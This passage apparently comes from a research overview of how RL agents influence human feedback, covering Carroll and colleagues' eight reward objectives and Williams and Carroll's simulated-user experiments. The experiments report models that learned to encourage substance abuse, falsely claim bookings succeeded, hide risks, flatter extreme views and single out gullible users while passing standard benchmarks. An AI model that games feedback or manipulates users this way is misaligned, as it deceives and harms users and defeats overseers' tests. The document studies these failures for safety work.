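Many people would object to what the system does to Bob but accept what the trainer does to Diana. The two cases have the same nodes, arrows, probabilities and rewards. A rule that uses only these must recommend the same action in both, so it can't match both judgments. Adding probabilities and rewards to a bare diagram therefore doesn't help determine which behavior is acceptable.

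One could reply that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact and express it as reward. Adding θ to the state doesn't help either, because the designer would still have to decide whether to judge the action that changed Bob's views by his earlier views or his later ones.

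Influence on feedback can also be part of a good design. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests training and interfaces that are meant to lead people to state preferences in the form a learning algorithm assumes, without changing their underlying reward function. In a diagram, this adds an arrow to the feedback but none to Θ*, as the robot's suggestive question about rocks does. The difference is that the interface is meant to make the answer more informative about Θ*, while the robot's question makes it less informative.

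The analyst also has to decide whose goal Θ* represents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate outputs (extension, evidence and authority) and finds that developers often leave the role unclear. An agent that changes a rater's mind corrupts only the feedback if raters are extending the designers' preferences to new cases, but it changes the goal itself if the raters' own views have authority.

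### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which of a person's states of mind to use when judging the agent. In one test case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. If an AI assistant encourages him to become one, he will come to dislike the life.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | How it fails |
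|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each step | pays for changing the person, as with Bob |
| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores all earlier objections; influences Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can lock in early views; can also push Derek into a life he will dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | the person as they would have developed without the AI | gives up on helping people develop beyond that; still pushes Derek into poetry |
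| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each step, provided their views develop as they would have without the AI | may leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | the person now, for one step only | chooses clickbait; limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | one state of mind that the designer considers correct | someone has to choose it; can still lead the person away from it |
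| ParetoUD | every state of mind the person could reach | may allow only inaction |

ParetoUD, one of two objectives the authors propose, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among these policies, it selects one that no other can beat under one reward function without doing worse under another. Bob's two reward functions conflict so sharply that only inaction qualifies. The authors conclude that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

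The third row applies to a design that seemed safe in the earlier diagrams. Carroll and colleagues note that an agent that maximizes initial reward and replans at every step is essentially the TI-ignoring agent. It gains nothing by changing its reward function, but it would still encourage Derek, because his current ambition favors poetry and the agent ignores that his ambition will change.

Online feedback doesn't necessarily correct lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers fit the reward model, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and when they retrain it, he says he wants more.

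### Language models and simulated users

Williams and Carroll tested the arrow from a model's answer to a user's rating. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

| Setting | Rated exchanges | What the model learned |
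|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | 1 | to encourage harmful behavior, such as substance abuse, in users who wanted encouragement |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | 2 | to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | 1 | to agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |

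The simulated users rated these answers more highly, and the model learned to give them within a few rounds of training. The experiments therefore show both an incentive and a learned behavior. Results were similar with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first set of runs, every user gave feedback that a model could exploit. In the therapy setting, Williams and Carroll then reduced the share of these users in steps to 2%. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the other users were independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart even when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

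Standard tests detected little of this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the difference in scores disappeared. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behavior. An analyst testing this arrow should therefore use conversations like those in training, and report results separately for the users who are easiest to influence.

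Filtering the data changed how the model influenced users. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped claiming false successes but learned to steer users away from booking. Developers therefore need to test the arrow again each time they block one kind of answer.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and Carroll thought repeating the training with real people would be expensive and ethically difficult. They cite evidence from real people in a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

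### Gaming or tampering

This behavior is feedback tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, but Williams and Carroll call it *feedback gaming*. They think "tampering" fits deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's preferences or values. They argue that their models exploited a flaw in how users already gave feedback, without changing the users. They add that one could describe the same behavior mathematically as a change to the user's reward function.

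The experimental setup supports the researchers' choice of word. Most of what the models did could earn reward only within a conversation of one or two rated exchanges, so a lasting change in a user would have brought little extra reward. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show a significant increase in harm. These experiments therefore don't show whether a model would learn to change people's preferences if doing so increased its reward.

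The arrows from answer to rating and from rating to reward remain under either name, and so does the incentive, but the remedy depends on which name is accurate. If a model exploits a fixed weakness, developers can choose better raters, show them the tool's error message or wait until the user knows whether the ticket exists. These remedies may come too late if the model has already changed the person.

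*REALab* uses "tampering" for moving either block. Moving one falsifies a single reading, as when a user believes one false report, while moving the other falsifies every later reading, as when a user's standards change. The paper argues that corrupting the function that computes feedback is no different from corrupting its output at every step, provided the agent receives the same numbers. This is reasonable for studying what the agent learns, but it leaves out the effect on the user.

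Developers could test whether a model has only gamed its users' feedback or has also changed how they judge answers. They would record how users rate a fixed set of answers, let them use the model for some weeks, reveal any false reports, and then ask them to rate the same answers again. A comparison group would do the same without the model. If the users' ratings change no more than the comparison group's, the model has only gamed their feedback. If they change more, the model has also changed the users, and the diagram needs an arrow from the agent's actions to the users' later judgment.
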